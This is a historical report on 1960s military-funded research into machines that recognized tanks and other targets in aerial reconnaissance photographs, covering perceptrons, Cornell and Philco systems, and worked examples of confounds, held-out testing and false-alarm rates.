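# Machine recognition of tanks in aerial photographs: military-funded research from the 1960s to the 1990s

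## Why the military wanted machines to search photographs, and how a perceptron learns

From about 1960, the US armed services and intelligence agencies funded research on machines to find tanks and other military targets in reconnaissance photographs. Some of these machines followed rules that engineers had worked out in advance. Others learned from examples. An experimenter showed the machine sample photographs with the right answers, and a fixed procedure adjusted the machine's settings whenever it got a photograph wrong. The best-known learning machine of the period was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. By the 1980s, the military called the field automatic target recognition (ATR) and had extended it to heat and radar images.

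Many people look up this history because of the tank story. In the story, the army trains a network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them, and it seems to work until somebody notices that the two sets were taken on days with different weather, and that the network had learned to tell the weather apart. Nobody has found a primary source for the story, and this report describes the machines that did exist before considering whether it happened.

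### More film than interpreters could study

A photo interpreter is a person trained to find and identify objects in reconnaissance photographs. In the United States, the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which served all the intelligence agencies, did much of this work. According to NPIC's *The Role of Imagery Exploitation in Fulfilling the Intelligence Objectives* (1965), an internal planning paper, the U-2 spy plane flew 82 missions in fiscal year 1959 and brought back over 450,000 feet of film. By 1965 the center was handling two satellite systems and 24 aircraft programs. Time's *South Viet Nam* reported that one technical squadron in the Vietnam war processed and interpreted 250,000 feet of film a month.

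NPIC said its staff had scanned every photograph in the building and made at least a preliminary readout, but the center fell behind on the detailed analysis that followed. Interpreters' time was scarce, and the first scan used some of it on frames that yielded nothing useful.

Imagery screening was therefore appealing. Machines would sort the photographs so that interpreters saw only those likely to contain a target, which assumes that most frames hold nothing of interest. The System Development Corporation, a computing contractor, was already working on it. Its speaker in the *Transactions of the Symposium on Photo Interpretation* was confident that cameras could collect the tens or hundreds of thousands of pictures needed at each look for weather and arms-control reconnaissance, but much less sure how anyone would process them. NPIC counted at least 20 major corporations developing automatic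 target recognition, judged the science "still in its infancy", and hoped for "relatively primitive" screening systems by fiscal year 1968.

Azriel Rosenfeld, who studied automatic photo interpretation with Air Force funding, saw no immediate prospect of replacing human interpreters except for the simplest tasks. In *Automatic Imagery Interpretation*, he explained that a machine reading print can easily pick out the characters, because they are black and the rest of the page is white. A vehicle in an aerial photograph has no standard brightness, and may differ from the ground around it only in texture or along an edge. He thought it somewhat more realistic to have a machine screen the photographs by setting the order in which people examined them.

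The army had meanwhile measured how well people did this first sorting. Thomas and Sadacca (1967), in *Rapid Screening of Tactical Imagery as a Function of Display Time*, tested 63 student interpreters who were about to graduate from the Army Intelligence School. Each student went through three sets of 15 black-and-white photographs. One set showed the wooded coast of Florida, and the other two, from the Second World War, showed snow-covered country around Bastogne and hedged fields in France. Of the students, 33 had 5, 15 or 25 seconds per photograph, with a different time for each set, and the other 30 had 10, 20 or 30 seconds. In that time they had to circle every area of military activity, such as vehicles, tracks or gun positions, and rate the photograph high, medium or low in intelligence value.

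The students correctly circled 11 percent of the areas at five seconds and 19 percent at thirty. Fewer than half of their circles were right at any speed. Between the shortest and the longest time, the average number of correct circles per set rose from about 10 to 18, but the number of wrong ones also rose, from about 15 to 26. The ratings were better. They agreed with expert interpreters' ratings for 48 percent of photographs at five seconds and 58 percent at thirty, and Thomas and Sadacca thought them good enough for some real screening. On the French fields, though, the ratings had practically no relation to how much military activity a photograph contained.

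The participants were students working in a hurry, and their photographs were crowded, averaging between five and nine areas of activity each. Real screening involves long runs of film with nothing on it, and the study didn't test how people cope with that. It does suggest that a machine could have been useful without being very good.

### The threshold logic unit and its corrections

The basic part of a perceptron is the threshold logic unit. It takes a set of numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ:

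output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

For a tank detector, an output of 1 would mean "tank" and 0 "no tank". The inputs might be brightness readings from points of the photograph, or the results of simple measurements on it. A large positive weight makes an input count heavily in favor of a tank, and a negative weight makes it count against one. Wilbur Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories who designed recognizers for hand-printed numbers, wrote that machines that decide by weighted sums were of interest because the designer need not assume anything about how the measurements are distributed, and because the machines are cheap to build (Highleyman 1962).

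A perceptron gets its weights from training. When the unit gives the right answer, the weights and threshold stay the same. When it outputs 0 and should have output 1, training adds each input to its own weight and lowers the threshold by one. When it outputs 1 and should have output 0, training subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by one.

As an invented example, a detector has three inputs, each either 1 or 0. The first is 1 if a patch of photograph contains a compact dark shape, the second if it contains a long straight line such as a road, and the third if the patch is bright overall. The weights start at 1, −1 and 0, and the threshold at 2. The experimenter presents patch A, a tank in sunshine, with inputs 1, 0 and 1. The weighted sum is 1×1 + (−1)×0 + 0×1 = 1, which is below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0 and misses the tank. The correction adds the inputs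 to the weights, which become 2, −1 and 1, and lowers the threshold to 1. The sum for the same patch is now 3, which is above the threshold, so the unit outputs 1.

The second weight did not change because its input was 0. The first and third changed by the same amount. The rule adjusts the weight of every feature that is present, so it treated the dark shape, which was the tank, the same as the brightness, which was only the weather.

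This begins to matter with two more patches. Patch B shows a shed under an overcast sky, so it contains a compact dark shape but no tank. Patch C shows a tank half under a tree on a sunny day, where the shape measurement fails. Training cycles through the three patches until the unit classifies them all correctly.

| Patch | Inputs | Tank? | Sum against threshold | Output | Weights afterwards | Threshold afterwards |
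|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1 | yes | 1 against 2 | 0, wrong | 2, −1, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | no | 2 against 1 | 1, wrong | 1, −1, 1 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | yes | 1 against 2 | 0, wrong | 1, −1, 2 | 1 |
| A | 1, 0, 1 | yes | 3 against 1 | 1, right | 1, −1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | no | 1 against 1 | 1, wrong | 0, −1, 2 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | yes | 2 against 2 | 1, right | 0, −1, 2 | 2 |
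| A | 1, 0, 1 | yes | 2 against 2 | 1, right | 0, −1, 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | no | 0 against 2 | 0, right | 0, −1, 2 | 2 |

After four corrections, the unit makes no mistakes on its training patches. The weight on the dark shape is now zero, so the unit detects tanks by brightness alone. It will classify an empty field in sunshine (inputs 0, 0 and 1) as a tank and miss a tank in plain view under cloud (inputs 1, 0 and 0).

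### Confounds, and tests on other photographs

Brightness in this example is a confound, a property that differs between the target and non-target images for reasons unrelated to the target. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example about people. Half of an imaginary population exercises, and those people never become overweight or develop heart disease. Among the rest, one person in three is overweight and one in three develops heart disease, independently of weight. Heart disease then affects one person in six overall but one in three of the overweight, so being overweight is a good predictor of it. But if everyone in this population became overweight and nothing else changed, the rate of heart disease would stay at one in six. A predictor can be accurate as long as the circumstances that produced the samples hold, even if it has nothing to do with the thing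 it predicts.

A confound is easy to overlook when the machine only classifies the photograph as a whole. Rosenfeld noted that it is hard to imagine an interpreter who knows that a picture shows vehicles but not where they are, while an automatic device might classify such pictures correctly time after time and be unable to locate a single vehicle. He was commenting on which tasks suit machines, but this limitation also leaves the experimenter with no marked spot to look at, and so no simple way to check what the machine based its answer on.

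The usual safeguard against overestimating a learning machine's accuracy is to test it on images kept out of training. Psychologists were using such held-out tests by 1931, according to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), because a predictor's error on the cases that shaped it is an unreliable guide to its error on new ones. In pattern recognition, the clearest early treatment is Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), published in Bell's technical journal. Highleyman described design and testing as separate, consecutive processes, each with its own set of sample patterns, and called the practice of counting errors on the test patterns "popular". An engineer who tested a tank detector on its own training photographs in 1962 would therefore have been going against published advice.

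Highleyman asked how far to trust the error count. If a machine gets 5 of 50 test patterns wrong, the natural estimate is an error rate of 10 percent, but with so few patterns the usual approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18 percent. He worked out intervals of this kind for recognition results that other people had already published. He also asked how to divide a fixed stock of samples between design and test. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (Afendras and Markatou, 2015) restates his criterion, which was to make the estimated error rate vary as little as possible from one sample to another. He concluded that the test share should never be smaller than the design share and should sometimes be much larger. This advice is expensive to follow when each sample is an aerial photograph of a tank. It has held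 up reasonably well, since Afendras and Markatou also arrive at an even split for a broad class of problems, though for methods that repeat the split many times.

None of this protects against a confound that runs through the whole collection. Suppose the experimenter in the invented example sets aside half the patches before training, as Highleyman recommended, and every tank patch in both halves comes from the sunny day. The detector that responds to brightness will pass the held-out test without an error. A held-out test can reveal that a machine has fitted the peculiarities of individual training images. To reveal that it relies on the weather, the test needs tanks under cloud and empty fields in sunshine. The experimenter must either think of the weather beforehand or collect the test photographs on another occasion and hope that conditions differ.

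### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a target, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a target in an image or patch that has none. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, and the weight of each depends on how many targets the test contains.

Suppose a strip of film is divided into 10,000 patches, 10 of which contain tanks, and a machine detects 90 percent of the tanks but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the empty patches. It will find 9 of the 10 tanks and also report about 500 of the 9,990 empty patches. The interpreter will receive about 509 patches, and about one in 57 will contain a tank.

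If the same machine is tested on 100 patches with tanks and 100 without, it reports 90 of the first and 5 of the second, so about 95 percent of its reports are correct. It is right about 185 of the 200 patches, and an experimenter could truthfully announce an accuracy of 92.5 percent. On the film, fewer than 2 percent of its reports are correct, because only one patch in a thousand contains a tank, compared with one in two in the test. Highleyman had noted that an experimenter who knows how often each class occurs needs a different test from one who does not.

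Whether 500 false alarms are too many depends on the job. They may be tolerable for screening, since the interpreter looks at 509 patches instead of 10,000 and misses only one tank, which is a better record than the army's students had. But they would be far too many for a weapon that fires at whatever the machine reports.

An experimenter who tests a machine on equal numbers of tanks and non-tanks can still report the two rates separately. But small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal, and a small test can miss them. A machine that raises false alarms on 3 percent of empty patches has about one chance in twenty of getting through 100 of them without any, and on the strip of film it would produce 300. To be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, an experimenter would need to test about 3,000 empty patches without a false alarm. The patches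 would have to come from many different photographs, because patches of the same field look much alike.

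## Perceptrons applied to reconnaissance photographs, 1958 to 1963

Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, where his group built one in hardware, the Mark I. By 1960 the laboratory was using it to test whether a perceptron could help interpret aerial photographs.

### The Mark I and who paid for it

*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the machine. Its sensors were 400 photoresistors in a 20 by 20 grid, mounted in a camera where the film would normally go. Each photoresistor closed a relay when it received enough light, so the machine received a picture of 400 points, each either on or off. A plugboard connected the sensors to 512 association units in an effectively random pattern. Each association unit was a threshold logic unit with fixed connections, some positive and some negative. Training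 changed only the weights of the connections from the association units to the eight response units, which gave the machine's answer.

Each weight was set by a potentiometer, a variable resistor that a small electric motor turned to change the voltage sent to the response unit. To correct a wrong answer, the operator threw a switch that sent current back to the motors of the active association units, then retested the machine every few seconds until the answer was correct. At full voltage, a motor turned its shaft only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute.

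The CIA's *Report on Perceptron (Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), a memorandum with technical papers attached, includes an exercise that works through the same arrangement on paper. ("Sanitized" replaces names that the agency deleted before release.) The task is to tell the letter P from the letter E, each in four positions. Ten sheets with holes in them serve as association units. The reader lays a sheet over a letter, counts the dots that show through the holes, and marks the unit as on if there are at least four. Each of the eight patterns gives a different combination of on and off units. Training then adjusts ten weights until the weighted sum is positive for every P and negative for every E. The weights apply to whatever features the holes pick up, whereas in the tank example of the previous section the experimenter chose the features.

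Rosenblatt (1961) wrote that the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's agency for funding science, had sponsored the Buffalo work since July 1957. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center helped with the Mark I. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022), a history of the CIA's interest in the perceptron based on declassified files, names the Naval Research Laboratory as the Navy sponsor instead. That seems to be a mistake, since the contract it cites, which also appears on the cover of the operators' manual, came from the Office of Naval Research.

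### Murray's silhouettes

Albert Murray, an engineer at the laboratory, tried the Mark I on photo interpretation under another Office of Naval Research contract and presented the results to the American Society of Photogrammetry in March 1961. In *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, he set such machines the modest goal of scanning large quantities of mostly uninteresting photographs for one kind of object. He called that object the target, but said he did not mean it as a military term.

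He could not use the photographs themselves because the Mark I, with 400 points and no shades of gray, would have reduced a good photograph to "an unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". (O'Connor writes that the sensors could detect differences in gray, but Murray was explicit that they could not.) He began with letters and simple shapes, then moved on to objects traced from aerial photographs. He filled in the outlines to make solid silhouettes and projected them from slides.

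| Target | Targets detected | False alarms on other images |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among other shapes | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle, among other shapes | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Silhouette of a ship, over clutter | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Silhouette of an aircraft in a revetment | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The machine found every X among the letters, but it also responded to every E and every O. To reduce the false alarms, Murray showed each image in four positions and combined the four answers. In a small test with the cross as target, this cut the false-alarm rate from 27 to 3 percent. He also tried negative training, in which he taught the machine not to respond to a few circles, lines and dots. Using both methods eliminated the false alarms on single shapes. But when he projected two shapes at once, negative training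 lowered the detection rate for the cross on a single look from 93 to 65 percent. Murray thought that further rounds of training might have prevented most of this loss, since he had given only one.

He used half of the Mark I to detect the ship. The silhouette always had the same orientation but could appear anywhere in the field of view. A second projector added a pattern of lines or dots to imitate sunlight glittering on the sea. The machine detected the ship in all 12 tests without this clutter and in 20 of 24 with it. It also falsely detected a ship three times when shown only the clutter.

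A revetment is a protective wall around a parked aircraft. Murray trained the machine to respond to a revetment with an aircraft inside and gave it a few empty revetments as negative examples. The machine gave two false alarms, both for aircraft standing on their own, and none for the empty revetments or a complex of sheds and personnel trenches.

Murray also tested the machine on a regular grid of dots "typical of a tank farm", meaning rows of storage tanks. After training on the full grid, the machine recognized it in all 20 tests at the original size. It recognized a four-by-six section in 80 percent of tests, the whole grid at six-tenths of its size in 40 percent, and the whole grid with a pattern of lines over it in 20 percent. He gave no false-alarm rate for this experiment.

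None of his targets was an armored vehicle. He described his training images only as a few examples and did not give their number. Each silhouette seems to have been a single drawing that he moved about the field, so the tests measured whether the machine could recognize the same ship in a new place, not whether it could recognize a different ship. With so few trials, a score of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62 percent to nearly 100 percent.

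However, the machine could not have learned the weather from these silhouettes, because the tracing had removed light, shadow and the tone of the film. The tracing had also removed most of the difficulty, because the person doing it had already decided where the ship ended and the sea began.

Murray thought shades of gray would be fairly easy to add, and expected the main difficulties to begin once the machine could take in actual photographs. It would then have to separate targets from each other and from their background, and recognize things that have no fixed outline. He proposed work on detecting edges and straight lines, and on machines that could classify a pattern and its parts at the same time.

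### Simplifying photographs in the darkroom

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California had already begun to work on the photographic side of the problem. *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (Brain, Childress and colleagues, 1960) describes their work for the Army Signal Research and Development Laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. SRI's catalogue lists the report under Duda and Munson (1967), but this must be an error, because the report describes meetings in April 1960 and sets out a program for July to September of that year.

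The project aimed to identify features such as road junctions and oil tanks and file their locations for users to look up later. "Tanks" throughout the report means storage tanks, and the project's stated targets did not include armored vehicles. Brain and colleagues thought no one could yet build a machine that matched a skilled observer. They wanted to remove from a photograph everything a simpler machine would not need.

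The researchers first copied a photograph repeatedly onto high-contrast film until only black and white remained. This lost too much detail because a single cutoff between black and white applied to the whole picture. A better method combined the negative with a positive copy whose tones were exactly reversed. When the two are perfectly aligned, they cancel out and leave an even gray. Shifting one slightly to the side lets light through along two sides of each object, which makes the picture look like a relief.

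To get a complete outline, they placed the two films back to back, so that the thickness of the film held the images 0.02 inch apart. They put this sandwich and a sheet of unexposed film on a turntable and shone a light on it at 45 degrees as it turned. Light leaked through at the boundaries on every side. Widening the gap to 0.085 inch suppressed fine detail and thickened the outlines of larger objects. Storage tanks 0.05 inch across on the negative vanished, while those 0.1 inch across came out fairly well.

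This process preserved buildings and other regular structures much better than vegetation and rough ground, as the researchers wanted. But the outlines of some objects depended on sunlight. If a flat roof reflects as much light as the ground around it, only its shadow distinguishes it, and the process yields half an outline. Under an overcast sky, there might be no outline.

By mid-1960, SRI researchers had tried their method of preparing photographs on only a few photographs, and they called their conclusions tentative. They had no classification results because their recognition machine, which was to have an 8-by-8 grid of sensors and use perceptron logic at first, was still under construction.

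### Cornell's photo interpretation automaton

The Cornell engineers took on the same task with a computer. Their paper "Design of a Photo Interpretation Automaton", which was attached to the 1963 memorandum, called the difficulty the segmentation problem. A recognizer must receive one pattern at a time, so a person or a machine must first determine where each pattern begins and ends. The engineers cited Murray's work as evidence that existing machines could recognize silhouettes. The remaining task was to produce the silhouettes from photographs, which they admitted looked "almost hopeless" where objects of very different sizes touched, lay inside one another or merged through their shadows.

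They divided simple objects into ribbons, such as roads and rivers, and blobs, such as aircraft, buildings, runways and storage tanks. They worked mostly on the blobs. A modified facsimile machine, paid for by two Navy offices, scanned each photograph at 50 points per inch and recorded each point as one of 16 levels of gray. An IBM 704 computer did the remaining processing.

The main detection filter compares each point with its surroundings. It draws a square frame, one point thick, around the point and calculates the mean *m* and the standard deviation *σ* of the brightness along the frame. If the point's own brightness is *A*, the computer marks it as part of an object when

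|*A* − *m*| ≥ max(1, *Kσ*),

and the engineers set *K* to 2. (The CIA's machine-read text garbles the formula, so it is uncertain whether a point exactly at the limit counted.) On fairly even ground with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.5, for example, the limit is 3, and a point of brightness 13 counts as part of an object. On rougher ground with a standard deviation of 3 the limit rises to 6, and the same point is ignored. The 1 in the formula prevents the limit from falling below one level of gray where the ground is almost uniform.

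If a cloud darkens every point by the same amount, *A* and *m* fall together, *σ* stays the same, and the filter marks the same points. If the cloud reduces all the contrasts in proportion, both sides of the comparison shrink together and the filter still marks the same points, at least until the limit reaches 1. A classifier that received only these silhouettes could therefore hardly have separated sunny photographs from cloudy ones by overall brightness. It might still have separated them by their shadows, because the filter marks points that are darker than their surroundings as readily as brighter ones.

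The engineers tried frames 8, 16 and 32 points wide on the same photograph. The 16-point frame reproduced a group of buildings best. The 8-point frame broke the buildings into pieces and the 32-point frame merged them, but only the 32-point frame picked up a seaplane ramp. The engineers thought one good silhouette from any of the filters was enough, because they expected the recognizer to reject the distorted versions from the others.

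The engineers were testing a second method for objects that have the same brightness as their background but a sharp edge. It uses the eight points around each point to estimate how steeply the brightness changes there. For the horizontal change, it subtracts the average of the three points on one side from the average of the three on the other. The computer then combines the horizontal and vertical differences to get the strength of the edge, and keeps the points where this exceeds a threshold.

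Outlines found in this way usually have gaps. To fill them, the computer goes to each edge point and adds a bonus to the edge strength of its neighbors. If a neighbor now passes the threshold, it becomes an edge point too. With a threshold of 10 and a bonus of 3, a neighbor of strength 8 would become an edge point, but one of strength 5 would not. Once an outline is closed, the computer can treat the area inside it as a solid silhouette.

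The next step was some smoothing to hold the silhouettes together and remove specks. Smoothing was slow on the computers of the time. W. D. Fryer and G. E. Richmond, in another paper in the file, calculated that averaging each point of a 100-by-100 picture over the 441 points around it would take 4.41 million multiplications and additions. Averaging along the rows first and then down the columns would take 420,000. At the 4,000 operations a second that O'Connor gives for the IBM 704, the first method would take about 18 minutes and the second less than two.

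The computer then copied each silhouette into a separate frame, moved its center of gravity to the middle, turned it so that its main axis was vertical, and scaled it to a standard size. This step, called prenormalization, removed differences in position, rotation and size before classification, so the recognizer did not have to learn an aircraft in every possible position. In one trial, however, it enlarged a speck of a few points so that it looked like a building. The computer therefore kept a record of the original size so that the recognizer could rule out such specks.

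The last stage was a trainable threshold logic unit. Its inputs could be random combinations of points, as in the Mark I, or measurements such as area and length. The system would then use the simple objects and their locations to identify larger ones, such as an airfield from aircraft near a runway and a group of buildings. The engineers also considered using the type of terrain around an object to help classify it. This was sensible because photo interpreters also rely on context, but it would again have let the machine learn the background instead of the object.

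The researchers had run the whole sequence up to recognition on a real photograph using contrast to detect objects, but not using edges. They had not measured how often it found the objects in a photograph, and wrote that they first needed a plausible criterion for this. They also considered their recognition data too sparse to support any definite claim.

More results followed in a presentation in Washington on December 20, 1962. The recognizer correctly classified all 240 silhouettes of four types of aircraft, 59 of 60 ships, 86 of 90 buildings and 59 of 60 "tanks". It raised false alarms on 8 of 270 other objects, or 3 percent. The tanks were probably storage tanks, since the engineers' paper lists these among the blobs and mentions no military vehicles. The silhouettes were artificial, made to resemble the output of the earlier stages, so the test did not address the segmentation problem.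 The illustrations for the talk do not show how many silhouettes the engineers had used for training, or whether the 720 in the test were new to the machine.

### Two briefings in March 1963

The Navy was about to end its funding when these results were obtained. According to O'Connor, NPIC's director, Arthur Lundahl, wrote to his head of research and development, John Cain, on March 11, 1963: "Is this device (Perceptron) something we want to support?" NPIC's planning staff attended a briefing on the perceptron on March 19 and one on a rival machine, CONFLEX I, on March 22. They gave their opinion of both machines in the memorandum of April 2.

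The staff called the perceptron program "deliberate, comprehensive and slow". The program had shifted mainly to finding, isolating and standardizing objects by other methods, and used the perceptron only for the final recognition. The staff expected it to be slow to produce usable equipment but valued it as a broad base of research. They noted that it would end in June because the Navy could no longer fund it.

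CONFLEX I, a "conditioned reflex computer", also had a grid of sensors, connected in many different combinations to a special-purpose digital computer that could learn. Its developers had begun work in late 1960 under an Air Force study contract and finished the prototype in November 1962. M. R. Uffelman had presented the machine that year at a convention of the Institute of Radio Engineers, in a session on artificial intelligence (IRE, 1962). At the NPIC briefing, CONFLEX I learned to identify pictures of people, apparently the company's own staff, and the visitors were impressed. The memorandum mentions no test on tanks or other vehicles. Other researchers simulated CONFLEX in tests in 1966, which a later section covers.

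The CONFLEX developers prenormalized the image by scanning it through a slit at many different angles and using the resulting pattern of signals. The Cornell group had studied a very similar system and rejected it because it failed when several images were in the field at once, which was again the segmentation problem. The CONFLEX version seemed to avoid this problem, but the planning staff did not know enough to be sure.

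They thought that small, energetic companies like this one might well build the first practical target recognizers, but they recommended definite support for what was apparently Cornell's program (the names are blacked out) and further investigation before any decision on the other. The company behind CONFLEX I later listed the machine among its earlier work in a proposal that survives as the CIA's *Development of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, in which it offered to train a recognizer on measurements from sample images.

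By June 1963, Cain's staff had concluded that all these learning machines were limited by their need for prenormalization. O'Connor describes an NPIC effort to develop the perceptron from 1963 through 1966, although most of the documents he cites for it date from 1963. In January 1966 the center awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition that did not include the perceptron, and the Mark I went to the Smithsonian the following year.

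## Philco's tank detector for the US Army, 1961 to 1968

While the Cornell engineers were classifying silhouettes of ships and storage tanks, a group at the electronics company Philco was designing a machine to detect armored tanks. The Army's Signal Corps paid for the project, as its laboratory at Fort Monmouth had paid for SRI's darkroom experiments. Gwern Branwen, whose online essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the tank story, suspects that the story grew out of this work.

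Few documents survive from the project. The engineers wrote a report in 1962 and a conference paper in 1964, the army classified their final reports, and in 1968 three of them published a defense of their approach. One of the three, Laveen Kanal, recalled the project in his 1991 foreword to a book on neural networks and statistical pattern recognition. His recollections are the only source for what happened to the final reports and the money, and he was writing about his own work nearly thirty years later.

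### From addresses to tanks

Philco's laboratory in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, already built machines that read print. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, it had demonstrated one that could read text from different typewriters, and it was building two address readers for the Post Office. The more advanced reader was expected to recognize all 50 states and 250 cities, at 36,000 letters an hour, by some time in 1963.

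Harley, Kanal and Randall (1968), in *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening*, compared their tank detector to some print readers of the period that worked in two stages. In those machines, simple circuits each detected one stroke, and a final circuit identified the character from the strokes. However, nobody could list in advance the parts by which to recognize a tank from above, the way an engineer can list the strokes of a letter.

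In their 1962 report, Harley, Bryan, Kanal, Taylor and Grayum studied what they called semi-automatic imagery screening. They already had a layered decision scheme in mind. As Branwen points out, they were also interested in correcting photographs for altitude and brightness before classification, a form of prenormalization. They considered several ways of simplifying the picture, including silhouettes, "lineness editing", which kept continuous lines and rejected clutter, and the Laplacian, which Philco later used.

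No single document describes the whole system. The two-level classifier and the reduction to black and white are from the 1964 experiments. The dimensions are from the 1968 paper, which gives them as typical values for an operational machine.

### Scanning the film

In a flying-spot scanner, a moving spot of light crosses the film line by line while a sensor measures how much light comes through at each point. Harley, Kanal and Randall assumed that each point covered one foot on the ground, so a frame showing 1,000 by 1,000 feet had a million points. A tank with a small border around it took up 12 by 25 points, or 300.

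The recognizer needs all 300 points at once, but the scanner delivers them one at a time, so the machine stores the most recent scan lines and reads off the points in a window the size of a tank. The paper illustrates this with a frame ten points wide and a window three points square. At first the window holds points 3, 4 and 5 from the first line, 13, 14 and 15 from the second, and 23, 24 and 25 from the third. When the next point arrives, every stored point moves up one place, and the window holds 4, 5, 6, 14, 15, 16, 24, 25 and 26. The window has moved one step across the photograph, and the machine makes a new decision.

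A tank can point in any direction. Philco's experiments suggested that the recognizer would tolerate an error of about three degrees either way, so it had to look for each target in 60 orientations. Philco's researchers remarked that oil tanks seemed to be a favorite object for experiments in target recognition because of their symmetry. A round oil tank looks the same in every orientation, so a recognizer needs to look for it in only one.

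### The Laplacian and the reduction to black and white

The Laplacian compares each point with the points next to it. In its usual digital form, if *b* is the brightness of a point and *b*₁ to *b*₄ are those of its neighbors above, below, left and right, the result is

*L* = 4*b* − (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + *b*₄).

For a point of brightness 120 with four neighbors of brightness 100, this gives 4 × 120 − 400 = 80. If the whole photograph is brighter by 50, the point is 170 and its neighbors are 150, and the result is still 680 − 600 = 80. The added brightness cancels out because the formula adds the point four times and subtracts each of the four neighbors once.

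The Laplacian also cancels out gradual changes in brightness. If brightness rises from 90 on the left of a point to 110 on the right, and is 100 at the point and directly above and below it, the result is zero. Harley and his colleagues wrote in 1962 that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale as well as low-spatial frequencies", meaning slow changes across the picture, which they thought mattered little for screening.

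The operation responds most strongly to isolated specks, then to corners, and least to straight edges. For a uniform patch of brightness 120 on ground of brightness 100, it gives zero at points well inside the patch. A point just inside a straight edge has one neighbor on the darker ground and gives 20, and a point just inside a corner has two and gives 40. An isolated spot of brightness 120 has four and gives 80.

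The machine then compared these values with a threshold and made each point black or white. Branwen found the 1964 paper's account of this step "somewhat opaque", so Philco's Laplacian may have differed from the usual one. For instance, it may have summed over more neighbors, which would still remove uniform brightness as long as the weights added up to zero.

### Dividing the target into small areas

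Harley, Kanal and Randall doubted that a single threshold logic unit, which relies on one weighted sum of all 300 points in a window, would be powerful enough to classify the window. A quadratic function also takes account of pairs of points, so it can represent more complicated differences, but for 300 points it has close to 45,000 coefficients. The army could supply only a few photographs of each enemy target. Estimates of the extra coefficients from so few samples would be so poor that the quadratic function might do worse than the weighted sum.

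Philco's researchers divided the window into small blocks that overlapped by about half. Their example used 27 blocks, each 5 by 6 points. Each block had its own threshold logic unit, which tested whether the block's 30 points resembled that part of a tank. The researchers expected a vehicle's useful features to be local, so that a small block could contain a whole feature.

The first-level functions in Kanal and Randall's *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964) were likewise designed from samples of the target class and of other images, and they made "sub-decisions" on local areas. Each unit received the label of the whole photograph. If the photograph showed a tank, the corner unit's 30 points counted as part of a tank, even if they contained mostly grass.

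### Calculating the weights

Philco's engineers did not train the units by correction, as a perceptron is trained. They calculated the weights from statistics of the samples, which makes the machine a statistically designed classifier. The 1968 paper doesn't print the formula for the weights, but it does name Fisher's discriminant function, the standard method for calculating a weighted sum that separates two classes:

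**w** = *S*⁻¹(**m**ₜ − **m**ₙ), and the output is "tank" if **w** · **x** ≥ *θ*.

Here **x** is the list of inputs, **w** the list of weights and *θ* the threshold. **m**ₜ and **m**ₙ are the average inputs for the tank and non-tank samples. *S* is a table of how much each input varies within a class and how much the inputs vary together, averaged over the two classes. An input gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between tank and non-tank samples and it varies little within each class.

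In an invented example, a block has three points, each 1 for black or 0 for white, and the points vary independently within each class. Each weight is then the difference between the two averages divided by the average variance. (A point that is black in a share *p* of the samples has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).)

| Point | Black in tank samples | Black in non-tank samples | Difference | Average variance | Weight |
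|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | −0.4 | 0.20 | −2.00 |

The threshold is 0.82, halfway between the average sums for the two classes. If only point 1 is black, the sum is 2.00 and the unit outputs "tank". If points 1 and 3 are both black, they cancel out and the output is "no tank". If all three are black, the sum is 0.83, just above the threshold, so the output is "tank".

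Small blocks help because the formula for the weights requires inverting *S*, which is impossible for 300 inputs unless there are at least 302 samples, counting tanks and non-tanks together. For 30 inputs, the minimum is 32 samples, though good estimates need many more. Harley, Kanal and Randall could use the same tank photographs to design all 27 units because each unit covered its own part of the picture.

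### The second level, and what makes it a network

The 27 outputs, each "tank" or "no tank", go to a second-level threshold logic unit, which makes the final decision. The designers calculated the second-level weights from a separate set of samples. This was sensible because the first-level units would do better on the photographs used to design them than on new ones, and a second level designed on the same photographs would have relied on them too heavily.

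The design has 810 first-level weights and 27 second-level weights, compared with 300 for a single weighted sum. But the designers never had to estimate more than 30 weights together. They considered the whole task roughly equivalent to designing one weighted sum for a target of 57 points.

In modern terms this is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its units are the same threshold logic units as in a perceptron, and the second level receives only the decisions of the first. A block that passes its threshold by a wide margin counts no more than one that barely passes, so the final result isn't a weighted sum of the 300 points and can make distinctions that no such sum can. This is true whether the weights were calculated or reached through repeated corrections, and which method was used can't be determined from the finished circuit.

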